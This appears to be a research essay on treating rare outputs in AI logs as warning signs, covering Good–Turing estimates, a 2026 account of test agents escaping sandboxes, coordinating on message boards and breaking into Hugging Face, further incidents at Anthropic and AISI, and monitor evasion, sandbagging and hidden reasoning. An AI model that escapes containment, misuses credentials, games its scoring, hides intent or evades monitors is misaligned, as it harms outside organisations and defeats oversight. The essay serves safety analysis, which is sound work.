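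Agents are harder to simulate because their actions can change files or affect live systems. For coding agents used inside OpenAI, the team had another model simulate the tools' responses. At first, a model asked to pick the real transcript over the simulated one chose wrongly 11.6% of the time. After the team gave the simulating model the original transcript, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only access to network services, the error rate rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected from guessing.

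Outside researchers don't have OpenAI's private conversations, but they can replay public ones. Estimates from 100,000 WildChat conversations were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for estimates from recent private data.

### Estimating what nobody has seen yet

An audit also leaves the question of how much unusual behaviour it has not yet found. Ecologists face a similar problem when they estimate how many species they have missed. The Good–Turing rule, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, gives a simple answer:

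chance that the next item is of a new kind ≈ n₁/n

Here n is the number of items seen so far and n₁ is the number of kinds that have appeared exactly once. Suppose an auditor has sorted 500 suspicious transcripts as follows.

| Kind of behaviour | Transcripts |
|---|---|
| Inventing a source | 211 |
| Claiming to have run code that it never ran | 139 |
| Skipping a required test | 90 |
| Editing files outside the task | 40 |
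| Four kinds seen twice each | 8 |
| Twelve kinds seen once each | 12 |

The chance that the next suspicious transcript shows a new kind of behaviour is about 12/500, or 2.4%. If the auditor had seen each of the 20 kinds at least twice, the estimate would be zero.

The rule works because kinds seen once are about as rare as kinds the auditor narrowly missed. If a kind has probability p, it appears exactly once in n items with probability np(1 − p)^(n−1). Summing this over all kinds gives the expected value of n₁. Dividing by n gives the sum of p(1 − p)^(n−1), which is the chance that an item belongs to a kind absent from n − 1 others.

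The estimate is the combined frequency of all unseen kinds and does not measure how dangerous they are. In the example, the 2.4% almost certainly covers several kinds, because a single kind that common would have appeared about 12 times in 500 transcripts. The estimate is also rough because so few kinds were seen exactly once, and its 95% range is about 0.7% to 4.1%.

The estimate also depends on how finely the auditor sorts behaviours. If the auditor could pair the twelve single cases into six broader kinds, n₁ would fall to zero, and the rule would suggest that nothing was left to find. *Besting Good–Turing* (2025) notes that the method helps most with rare items and does worse than simple frequencies for common ones.

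An extension of the rule predicts how many new kinds will appear in t times as many further items:

new kinds ≈ t·n₁ − t²·n₂ + t³·n₃ − …

Here n₂ is the number of kinds seen twice, n₃ the number seen three times, and so on. For another 500 transcripts, t is 1, and the first two terms give 12 − 4 = 8 new kinds. For another 5,000, t is 10, and the same two terms give 120 − 400 = −280, which is impossible. Statisticians therefore use "smoothed" versions that reduce the weight of the later terms.

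Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, used a smoothed version to estimate how many mathematical theorems language models could name. They asked each of several models 30,000 times to name 20 theorems, checked the answers against reference sites and merged different names for the same theorem. ChatGPT-4o named 702 distinct theorems and ChatGPT-3.5 named 868. But more of ChatGPT-4o's theorems came up rarely, so its estimated total was higher (1,189 against 1,064).

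To check the method, Li and colleagues used between a quarter and half of the answers to predict how many new theorems would appear in the rest. The predictions were close, but they covered at most three times as many further answers as the method had seen, while the estimated totals extrapolate to 100 times as many. Clearer instructions and more varied sampling increased the totals, so the totals measure what a model will name under particular conditions. Li and colleagues add that a model may name a theorem without understanding it.

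*Forking* (2026) applied Good–Turing estimation to the different ways that text can continue after a sequence of tokens. The estimates tracked how novelty varied with the sequence's frequency, but they were too low overall, which is worse than overestimating when the aim is to find dangerous behaviour.

Like a forecast from a small test, the estimate applies only to the same model with similar users. A successor may have new behaviours, as GPT-5.1 did.

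The estimate also covers only the kinds of behaviour the auditor can recognise. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) defines it as the fraction of items in a sample that appear exactly once, so someone has to decide when two items are the same. If a model reading the transcripts labels every stolen solution "routine investigation", the theft will never count as a new kind of behaviour, however many transcripts the model reads.

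## Have rare behaviours in real logs preceded serious incidents?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to attack it. OpenAI later published a technical report that traces related behaviour back to the spring, so we can compare what the agents did early on, how staff interpreted it, and what happened next.

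Most of the agents ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. They were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a given software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone and without internet access. It had switched off the safeguards its products use because the test was supposed to measure the models' full ability.

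### Nine weeks of signals

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What staff did | Time before the intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 8 | In a training run, an agent with an impossible task tried to get outside access and failed | OpenAI reports no response | 64 days |
| May 12 | In another training run, an agent left a note asking other agents for a missing file | OpenAI reports no response | 60 days |
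| May 26 | Agents reached the internet, partly with the help of information in such notes | Around this time, a team noticed the notes and some disallowed internet access | 46 days |
| June 27 | Agents taking ExploitGym scanned the internal network | Staff traced an alert to the test and judged that it need not stop | 14 days |
| July 4 | Heavy activity by agents crashed the service that supplied their software packages | The next day, staff found that agents had gained administrator control, and took the service offline | 7 days |
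| July 7 | Agents began new test runs | Staff had rebuilt the service and allowed tests to resume | 4 days |
| July 11–13 | Agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers and downloaded four private code repositories | Nobody at OpenAI noticed | |
| July 19 | Agents broke further into OpenAI's own systems | An alert led staff to stop the tests, and a day later they found the link to Hugging Face | |

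Hugging Face had announced the break-in on July 16 without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data.

The staff who handled the June 27 alert had worked out that agents were leaving each other messages and using the package service to reach other parts of the network, and they judged this tolerable. After the July outage, staff fixed the weakness that the agents had used and wiped the messages by rebuilding the service. But OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message system or understand why it mattered. The fix closed one route but did not address the agents' tendency to look for others. On July 8, the day after tests resumed, agents were back on the internet and had a new message board.

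On May 26, agents on an unrelated project had also used login tokens that Hugging Face users had accidentally made public, and created repositories on the platform. OpenAI has no evidence that this contributed to the July attack, but it was a milder version of the same behaviour, since the agents were using other people's credentials on Hugging Face to get material for a task.

The agent on May 8 tried to escape and failed, and other agents succeeded 18 days later, so the propensity appeared before the capability. A monitor that recorded only successful escapes would have missed the first attempt. The agents and their tasks were different, so the 18 days do not measure how quickly any one model improved.

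### What OpenAI found when it looked back

After the attack, OpenAI searched millions of past runs, including the reasoning that models write before they act. Cheating had become more common over the training runs that produced the research model. In one of those runs, agents increasingly probed off-limits parts of their computing environment.

Training had sometimes rewarded this. One agent, which had to recreate a program without seeing the original, obtained the original and copied it, and the scoring system gave it credit. OpenAI found that training had also reinforced improvised communication between agents, which had appeared in rare cases. The agents that set up the July message board came from a model trained while the earlier message board was available, so the May notes may have been a partial cause of the July behaviour as well as a sign of it.

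OpenAI then measured unauthorised communication during one training run. The overall rate stayed roughly flat, but the more serious forms, such as sharing data that other agents were not supposed to have, rose sharply. A simple count of outliers would not have revealed the change, as these invented figures illustrate.

| Stage of training | Harmless notes | Serious exchanges | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
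| Early | 1,000 | 1 | 1,001 |
| Middle | 1,000 | 5 | 1,005 |
| Late | 1,000 | 20 | 1,020 |

The total rises by 2%. A count of about 1,000 typically varies by around 32 in either direction by chance, so the total alone would give no reason to worry. The number of serious exchanges rises twentyfold, which is very unlikely to be chance.

Once an outcome is known, it is easy to choose a definition of "serious" that fits it. A scale written beforehand avoids this. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a collection begun before the attack, grades each incident on two such scales. Overreach is how far an agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope, and deception is what it did to avoid detection. Each scale has four levels, based on how much oversight was needed to catch or stop the agent.

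The behaviour was also concentrated in certain tasks. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model has ever solved, some of which are probably impossible. The 198 unsolved tasks make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as any other. Agents were also more likely to join the board when they were allowed to reason more. A developer who looked mainly at short, solvable tasks would have seen far fewer early signs.

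### How one discovery reached hundreds of agents

METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, investigated the agents' behaviour at OpenAI's offices. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents communicated on the main message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and 13. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most never took part.

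More than 50 agents were posting on the board within a few hours of the first message. On July 11, one agent found a way to read files on a Hugging Face server and another posted the method. The share of the board's active agents taking part in the attack then rose from about 20% to over 90%.

Forecasts from small tests usually assume that attempts are independent, but here they weren't. Suppose each of 1,200 agents has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a way into an outside system. If they work alone, there is a 70% chance that at least one succeeds, and on average 1.2 of them do. If the first to succeed tells everyone, the chance is still 70%, but the average number of agents with access rises to about 840, so the rate of discovery for a single agent would be a poor guide to the damage.

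This is a reason to treat the May 12 notes as more serious than they looked. Asking for a missing file is harmless, but a working channel between agents makes every other rare success more dangerous.

The agents' reasons for attacking would have been hard to foresee. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents had worked out within hours how to produce the correct answer to any task. But the agents believed the scoring system would read their transcripts and reject an answer obtained by cheating. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI had no such transcript check, so the agents could have submitted the answers and passed.

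Wijk and colleagues could not read all the transcripts themselves and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to analyse them. They found errors in its analysis and expect that others remain. Their evidence comes almost entirely from July 7 onwards, so OpenAI is the only source for what happened in May.

### Did the signs predict the attack?

OpenAI concedes that, "with the benefit of hindsight", some of the early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Some signals would have required more hindsight than others. Researchers found the trends in probing and communication by searching old logs for behaviour they already knew had led to an attack, but staff saw the disallowed internet access in late May, the network scan in June and the administrator takeover in July as they happened or soon after.

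A history that works backwards from disasters can show how often warning signs lead to disaster only if it also includes the signs that led to nothing. Suppose a company has completed 1,000 training runs, that two led to serious incidents, and that agents had probed out-of-bounds systems in both. To work out how often such probing is followed by a serious incident, the company would also need to know how many of the other 998 runs included it.

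| | Probing is rare in other runs | Probing is common in other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with probing and a serious incident | 2 | 2 |
| Runs with probing and no serious incident | 8 | 398 |
| Chance that a run with probing leads to a serious incident | 20% | 0.5% |

An investigator who studied only the two incidents would write the same history in both cases. Nobody has published the figures needed to tell which column is closer to the truth. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports a METR proposal that would help. Under it, companies would log such incidents systematically, and outside researchers could search training data for how often similar behaviour occurred.

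The limited evidence suggests that the mildest signs are common. In its own tests of various companies' models, METR judged more than 100 solutions to be cheating. Calculator hacking, in which GPT-5.1 passed off arithmetic as web research, may be another oddity that led to nothing serious. So on its own, the failed attempt on May 8 was probably weak evidence that an attack was coming.

The later signals were much stronger. By the end of May, agents had reached the internet without permission and cooperated to do it. That was good reason to expect them to do both again if they had similar tasks and tools, though it gave little sign that hundreds of them would attack one company in July. The administrator takeover that staff found on July 5 was itself a serious incident, so deciding whether to resume tests after it did not require interpreting a faint warning.

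OpenAI also says that its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is not a blind test, because OpenAI expanded the system after the attack and knew what the attack looked like. We would also need to know how many false alarms the system would have raised in the preceding months to judge its value. A day's warning is far less than nine weeks, but it would have been enough to stop the tests.

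The signals are also good evidence of what a model can do, but weaker evidence of how often it would do it elsewhere. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that the software and instructions it uses in its products could cut the rate at which models compromised infrastructure in ExploitGym more than a hundredfold, though the models presumably knew as much about hacking as before. A rate measured without these protections can therefore greatly overstate how often a model would do this in ordinary use.

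### Did other incidents have milder forerunners?

In the sandbox test where Mythos Preview published its own exploit, a simulated user had told it to try to escape. The escape was therefore evidence of capability, and only the publishing was evidence of propensity, because nobody had asked for it.

Milder behaviour had been recorded earlier, but it only loosely resembled the later incident. Anthropic had seen the model exploit its scoring during training and could not tell how this would carry over to real use. Its automated audits had trouble simulating long sessions on networked computers, where the serious incidents occurred. Before staff could use the model as an agent, a 24-hour check found that it sometimes claimed to have completed steps it hadn't. The check found no evidence of a coherent harmful goal, and the team recommended going ahead. A few dozen significant incidents followed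 during internal use. Anthropic also noted that the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, had sometimes taken concerning actions to get around obstacles.

Counting reckless acts would have been misleading here too, because they became rarer as the danger grew. Every version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic used appeared safer than Opus 4.6 in tests of how the model tends to behave. Anthropic attributes the greater danger to the model's abilities and to the harder, less supervised work that people gave it. It compares the model to a skilled mountain guide, who may put clients in more danger than a novice would by taking them on harder climbs. If reckless acts became half as common but each did ten times as much damage, the expected damage would be five times as high.

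In February 2026, Anthropic noticed the model addressing comments to "the reviewer" in tasks that had no reviewer, and padding its answers with caveats to exploit a reward for honesty. The company acted on this early sign by discarding three days of training and resuming from an earlier checkpoint, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Nobody can know what the model would have done otherwise. When such a response succeeds, no incident follows, so a collection of incidents will tend to leave out the signs that people acted on.

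After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations in 6 of 141,006 runs, or about 1 in 23,500. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. The rate is hard to interpret because four of the six runs involved the same test and target. It must also be higher among runs with accidental internet access, but Anthropic doesn't give that figure.

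These incidents revealed little new capability, since the models used basic methods such as exploiting weak passwords, but they revealed more about how the models tend to behave. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that the target was real, and carried on. Mythos 5 suspected that it was on the real internet, but reasoned its way back to believing it was in a simulation. A newer research model eventually concluded that its target was real and stopped. Anthropic cautions that three isolated cases are not a controlled comparison, but they contradict any simple rule that each model will misbehave worse than the last.

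According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, an early version of Opus 4.6 accessed outside systems in January, in a test built by the same partner. Anthropic didn't find this in its logs until August. If it had checked those transcripts in January, it might have fixed the error before the other incidents, which began in April.

That wider search also provides a rare count of warning signs that did not lead to a serious incident. A first scan for traces of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts. Anthropic then had Claude review them and found the four known incidents and no others as severe, or one incident for every 2.3 million flagged transcripts. Web addresses are a much cruder sign than an attempted escape, so the number of flagged transcripts per incident would surely be lower for escape attempts.

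AISI had a similar surprise a few days after OpenAI's disclosure. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise in which AISI deliberately gave agents internet access. In 10 of these runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. In the worst case, Mythos 5 invented several people online and used them to press a software maintainer to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused.

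This behaviour was not rare under those conditions. Mythos 5 accounted for nine of the ten runs, about 21% of the 43 it made. AISI had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models, and says it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. It did not know whether it had missed milder cases in its own past tests, and began an audit to find out. A milder form had been recorded elsewhere. Anthropic says its earlier system cards had described both failings it sees in these incidents, recklessness and a tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way justifies continuing.

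METR's collection shows that unauthorised actions by agents were publicly known before July. As of June 2026 it contained 44 incidents, of which 25 involved both overreach and deception. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer inspection. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence.

The collection is much less useful for judging whether mild incidents lead to severe ones. METR picked 18 of the cases from its own tests because they looked interesting, took 24 from public documents and received two anonymously from companies. It lists 13 incidents for Mythos Preview and one for Opus 4.6, but the difference may mostly reflect how much Anthropic published about each. The entries are separate episodes, so they don't show whether a milder form of a given behaviour appeared earlier. METR says it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that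 companies missed or did not disclose.

An Anthropic experiment avoids some of the problems of working backwards from incidents. Researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 real training environments in which models had cheated or could cheat, then tested it in simulations based partly on the OpenAI and AISI incidents. The model tried to break out of its simulated sandbox and attacked simulated outside companies. It misbehaved more than the same model did before this training, and more than several of Anthropic's public models.

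This experiment is better evidence that cheating in training can lead to serious attacks than the incident histories are, because the researchers changed the training and compared the results. However, they exposed the model to much more cheating than a developer would knowingly allow, and another model simulated all of its tools. The experiment doesn't show how much cheating it takes to produce such attacks, or how often a few early cases of cheating in an ordinary training run would lead to them.

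## When does an odd output justify action?

Anthropic's first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts, but only four contained a serious incident. Even a very accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when it searches for something very rare.

Suppose a company searches 10 million transcripts, and 10 of them contain a true sign of a dangerous capability. Its detector catches 9 in 10 true signs and wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 of the other transcripts. It will flag about 9 true signs and 10,000 harmless transcripts, so any given flag has only about a 1 in 1,100 chance of being right. In general:

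chance that a flag is right = s·b / (s·b + f·(1 − b))

Here b is the base rate (the share of transcripts that contain a true sign), s is the share of true signs that the detector catches, and f is the share of harmless transcripts that it flags. If 1 transcript in 100 contained a true sign, 90% of the same detector's flags would be right.

A second check of the flagged transcripts, with the same accuracy, helps enormously if its errors are independent of the first detector's.

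| Checks | True signs left | False alarms left | Chance that a flag is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 9 | 10,000 | 0.09% |
| Two independent detectors | 8 | 10 | 45% |
| Two detectors that share a tenth of their false alarms | 8 | 1,000 | 0.8% |

At five minutes per transcript, one person would need more than 800 hours to read the first set of flags and an hour and a half to read the second.

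Two similar language models may not make independent errors. If they were trained on similar text and follow the same instructions, they are likely to misread the same transcripts. For example, both could flag a student's harmless security exercise as a real attack. They can also miss the same true signs. Claude Opus 4.6 classifies searching a project's history for the solution as routine, and any model that does the same might miss such a sign.

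The second check is more likely to be independent if it uses a different kind of evidence. If a model flags a transcript because an agent seems to have attacked a server, someone can look for the connection in the server's records. A developer can also add known examples to the transcripts and see how many the checks catch. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a similar check, in which the wider scan found all four known incidents again. This suggests the scan would catch similar incidents, but its first stage looked for traces such as web addresses, so the result is weaker evidence that it would catch attacks that leave no such traces.

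### Repeating the odd result

Once a person has confirmed that an output is as strange as it looks, the developer can run the same context many more times to see how often the behaviour recurs. In AISI's hacking exercise, Mythos 5 acted against real people in 9 of 43 runs, a count that Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) repeats. A single such run might have been a freak event, but with 43 runs the 95% interval for the true rate is roughly 10% to 36%, so the behaviour was common under those conditions.

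With a long task, it helps to restart from just before the odd action as well as from the beginning. Suppose an agent notices a weakness in 1 run of 1,000 and exploits it in half of those runs. An attack would occur in about 1 of every 2,000 full reruns, but in about half of the reruns that start just after the agent notices the weakness. Comparing the two rates shows that attacks are rare mainly because the agent rarely notices the weakness.

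Failing to reproduce an output doesn't prove it was a fluke. If it never recurs in 100 reruns, its rate in that context is probably below 3%, which could still mean thousands of cases in heavy use.

Small changes to the context help testers tell a skill from a coincidence. If a model solves a hard problem but fails when the tester changes the numbers, it may have memorised the answer. The tester should also search the files, web pages and tool outputs that the model could see for a leaked solution. A harmful act that occurs only with one exact wording of the prompt is less likely in ordinary use, but an attacker could still copy that wording.

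Developers should run the same tests on earlier models, because a behaviour that testers haven't seen before may not be new. Suppose a new model breaks into a practice server in 5 of 1,000 attempts, while its predecessor failed in all 100 of its attempts. A predecessor with the same 0.5% success rate would still have a 61% chance of failing all 100. Before calling the skill new, the developer should give the predecessor 1,000 attempts with the same tools and time limits.

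### Errors in the grading

When a model rarely succeeds at a task, an automatic grader's false passes can outnumber the real successes. Suppose a model truly succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, and the grader wrongly passes 1 failure in 1,000. Over 10,000 attempts, the grader will report about 11 successes, of which about 10 are false. Checking all 11 by hand is quick. Some may be cases in which the model tampered with the test, which would be evidence about its propensities but not about the skill being tested.

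Graders also reject correct answers, and this error is harder to find because there are thousands of recorded failures to check. If a person rereads 300 of those failures and finds no mistakes, the grader's error rate among failures is probably below 1%. But with nearly 10,000 failures, the grader could still have rejected up to about 100 correct answers, while the results contain only one genuine success.

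### Why extreme results shrink

The most extreme result in a large sample usually looks weaker when someone repeats the test, an effect called regression to the mean. Suppose 1,000 prompts each have a 5% chance of producing some behaviour, and a tester runs each one 20 times. At least one prompt will probably show the behaviour in five or more runs, an apparent rate of at least 25%. That high rate is due to chance, so the prompt's rate in a new set of runs will average 5%.

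If the prompts' true rates really differ, a high result falls only part of the way back to the average on a repeat test. Say the true rates average 5% and follow a Beta distribution with parameters 1 and 19. A prompt that showed the behaviour in 5 of 20 runs would then be expected to show it in 15% of new runs. That is well below 25% but still three times the average, so a weaker repeat result doesn't mean the original sign was false. The tester should estimate the rate from the new runs alone, because luck in the first set helped select the prompt.

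Regression to the mean can also make a useless fix look effective. A developer who finds the worst prompt, changes the model and tests it again will usually see an improvement even if the change did nothing. Rerunning the unchanged model at the same time would show how much of the improvement was due to chance.

### What a clean log can mean

A model's logs may show no warning signs because the model lacks the capability, because nobody asked for the dangerous behaviour, because the model recognised a test, or because it deliberately underperformed, which researchers call sandbagging. A million conversations about cooking and homework provide almost no evidence about whether a model can attack a power station.

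Gaps in the evidence can come from the search or from the tests. Anthropic's July scan missed a set of transcripts from tests with internet access, including one that contained the January incident. When METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, it could tell that the model was stronger than an early version of Mythos Preview, but it could not establish an upper limit on the model's capabilities because it had too few tasks that were hard enough.

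The absence of odd outputs is harder to interpret when a model can hide what it is doing. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026), written for AISI, reports that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. Newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, and are better at leaving specified content out of that reasoning when told to. When researchers asked models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes, newer ones more often got past a monitor that saw only their actions. AISI also presents this work in a blog post, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

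These results show what models can do when instructed, not how often they hide things in ordinary use. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, notes that monitors still caught almost all the escapes that needed the most complex actions. It also describes a pre-release test in which Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in nearly every run whether it was being evaluated. A model can consider this without changing its behaviour, but a clean result from such a test is weaker evidence of how it will behave in real use.

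Training can also remove the visible signs of a behaviour without removing the behaviour. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) describes an experiment in which a model was penalised during training when its written reasoning showed an intention to cheat on programming tasks. The model learned to hide the intention and kept cheating, so counting only the admissions would have suggested an improvement.

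A sudden fall in warning signs can therefore need as much investigation as a rise. Evaluators can check for odd gaps between related skills. If a model writes excellent software but fails simple hacking exercises that need the same knowledge, it may be deliberately underperforming. Extra training on the exercises would help show whether it is, because a model that already has the skill should improve after very few examples.

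### How far below the danger level an alert should be

Developers can allow for late or imperfect tests by setting an alert threshold below the level of capability they consider dangerous. The size of this margin depends on how quickly the capability grows, how often they test for it, how long they need to respond and how much their tests underestimate it.

Suppose a model becomes dangerous when it succeeds half the time, which means odds of 1 to 1, and its odds double every month.

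| Reason for the margin | Doublings needed | Alert threshold so far |
|---|---|---|
| The developer tests every three months | 3 | 11% |
| Safeguards take two months to install | 2 | 3% |
| A skilled user could get four times the measured odds | 2 | 0.8% |

Together, the seven doublings put the threshold at odds of 1 to 128, or a success rate of about 0.8%. So when a skill grows quickly and safeguards take time, a rare success may be the right trigger for action. The developer would need nearly 400 attempts per test to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success at that rate. With monthly tests, ready-made safeguards and no underestimate, the threshold could be 33%.

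### What the rules require

Google's "early warning evaluations" use this approach. In April 2026, the company updated its framework, adding "tracked capability levels" in some fields to identify less extreme risks sooner (Google DeepMind, 2025, page later extended). *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, welcomes this change but criticises the framework for relying on the company's own judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders.

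Anthropic has moved away from fixed triggers. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company's first *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in 2023, committed it to pausing development and deployment if a model was about to reach the next capability level without adequate safeguards. Anthropic replaced this policy with a substantially different version in February (Anthropic, 2026). The July 2026 text of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) relies on periodic risk reports, in which the company argues from all its evidence, and on outside reviews of those reports.

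The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines "High" and "Critical" levels of capability in biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI self-improvement. Automated tests first indicate whether a model may have reached one of these levels, and experts then investigate more deeply. An internal safety group uses both sets of findings to advise the company's leaders on safeguards.

Governments have partly built on such frameworks. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, asks companies that sign it to define risk levels, include a safety margin for errors in testing, and run open-ended tests for unexpected behaviour. Companies must report serious incidents within deadlines that depend on the harm, such as two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

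California's SB 53, passed in 2025, gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Most categories of incident require actual harm. The exception is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, which counts if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. New York's RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report.

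| Text | What prompts a response | Is one rare success enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Google's framework | A test result above an alert threshold | Only if Google sets the threshold that low |
| Anthropic's policy | The overall argument in a risk report | Not automatically |
| OpenAI's framework | Evidence that a model has reached a defined level | Not automatically |
| EU code | A level of risk, or a serious incident | No, although one serious incident requires a report |
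| California's SB 53 | A critical safety incident | No, although one act of deception can require a report |

A single rare success at a hard task does not automatically trigger action under any of these texts. This is reasonable, since one success in 10,000 may be a grading error. But the reporting duties mostly apply after harm or a serious breach has occurred. A failed escape attempt like the one at OpenAI on May 8 would probably not have required a report under any of the texts.

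Even a written threshold leaves room for dispute. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but judged it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). METR had more access than outsiders usually get, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers of the published version therefore can't check whether the threshold was crossed.

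### METR's review of an argument from silence

Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* relies heavily on the absence of warning signs to argue that catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions, is unlikely. One of its main claims is that the company's models probably lack strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to evade the oversight that Anthropic depends on. If so, a severely misaligned model would probably have left some evidence.

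Part of the argument is that a harmful model would probably make several attempts, many of them in places that Anthropic monitors, so at least one would be caught. If a monitor has an independent 30% chance of catching each attempt, it has a 97% chance of catching at least one of ten. But if there is a 30% chance that the monitor always recognises the model's method and a 70% chance that it never does, the chance of catching at least one of ten is still only 30%.

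The value of a clean record depends on how likely the monitoring was to reveal a problem. Suppose someone initially thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous, and the monitoring never raises false alarms.

| Chance that monitoring would reveal a dangerous model | Chance that the model is dangerous after a clean record |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 10% | 9.1% |

METR's reviewers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), agreed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the risk was probably low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. In terms of the table, they doubted that the first row applied.

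An argument based on limited capabilities gets weaker as models improve. Anthropic acknowledges in its report that models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, and that relevant capabilities and propensities could change suddenly with scale.

The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked publication, although it removed nothing. Some examples in the internal version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A reader of the public version could therefore have trusted the clean record too much.

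METR had disagreed with Anthropic about evidence before. Anthropic had claimed that there was very little catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research, and METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic had not adequately supported this conclusion. A conclusion can be right without good evidence for it, but a developer that reasons the same way about a more dangerous model may not notice when the conclusion becomes wrong.

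### Pausing or carrying on

A pause is worthwhile if the chance that the sign is true, multiplied by the harm that pausing would then prevent, exceeds the loss from pausing. Suppose each pause loses one day of work, and pausing on a true sign prevents damage equivalent to 1,000 lost days. The company should then pause whenever the chance that the sign is true is above 0.1%.

In the example of 10 million transcripts, pausing on every flag from one detector would take about 10,000 days and prevent damage equivalent to 9,000 days. Pausing only when two independent detectors agree would take 18 days and prevent damage equivalent to about 8,000 days. Adding a second check can therefore make pausing clearly worthwhile instead of wasteful, even though it means missing one more true sign.

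Nobody understands these consequences well. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that no settled methods exist for measuring whether increasingly powerful models might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to say with confidence how large the risk could be even a few months ahead.

The argument for pausing is that the harm may be irreversible, while the delay usually isn't. A pause also gives the developer time to rerun the test and fix whatever went wrong. After the incident in its hacking exercise, AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and resumed most of its testing about two months later, as it explains in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It had committed to three changes before restarting the riskiest tests: tighter control of internet access, live monitoring, and a reassessment of how it designs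 its tests. According to Cotra, OpenAI and Anthropic also reported slowing some reinforcement learning to improve safety after the incidents of 2026.

One argument against pausing on weak signs is that staff who investigate hundreds of false alarms may start to dismiss every alarm, including a real one. Pauses also delay useful work, such as finding and fixing security flaws, and a company that stops alone may lose ground to a less careful competitor. In a reply quoted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, makes the related argument that a company has far more influence on the rest of the industry's safety practices if it is among the leaders. He also defends the changes to Anthropic's policy as necessary for flexibility. Nathan Calvin, the critic he was answering, objects that the new policy abandons the company's commitment to slow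 down or stop on its own if it can't show that the risk is acceptable.

The worry about competitors applies to long pauses in a company's main development work, so it is a poor reason to let a single suspicious test run continue. Stopping the test behind OpenAI's June 27 alert, for example, would have been a small loss compared with the attack that followed two weeks later. Rereading a transcript takes minutes and rerunning the model on the same context may take hours, so one unexplained output is enough to justify either. Stopping the run makes sense if the agent may be reaching real systems, even before anyone has reproduced the behaviour. Delaying a whole model is much more disruptive, and the case for it is strongest when the behaviour recurs in new runs, can't be explained by a grader error, and could cause serious harm before the next test.
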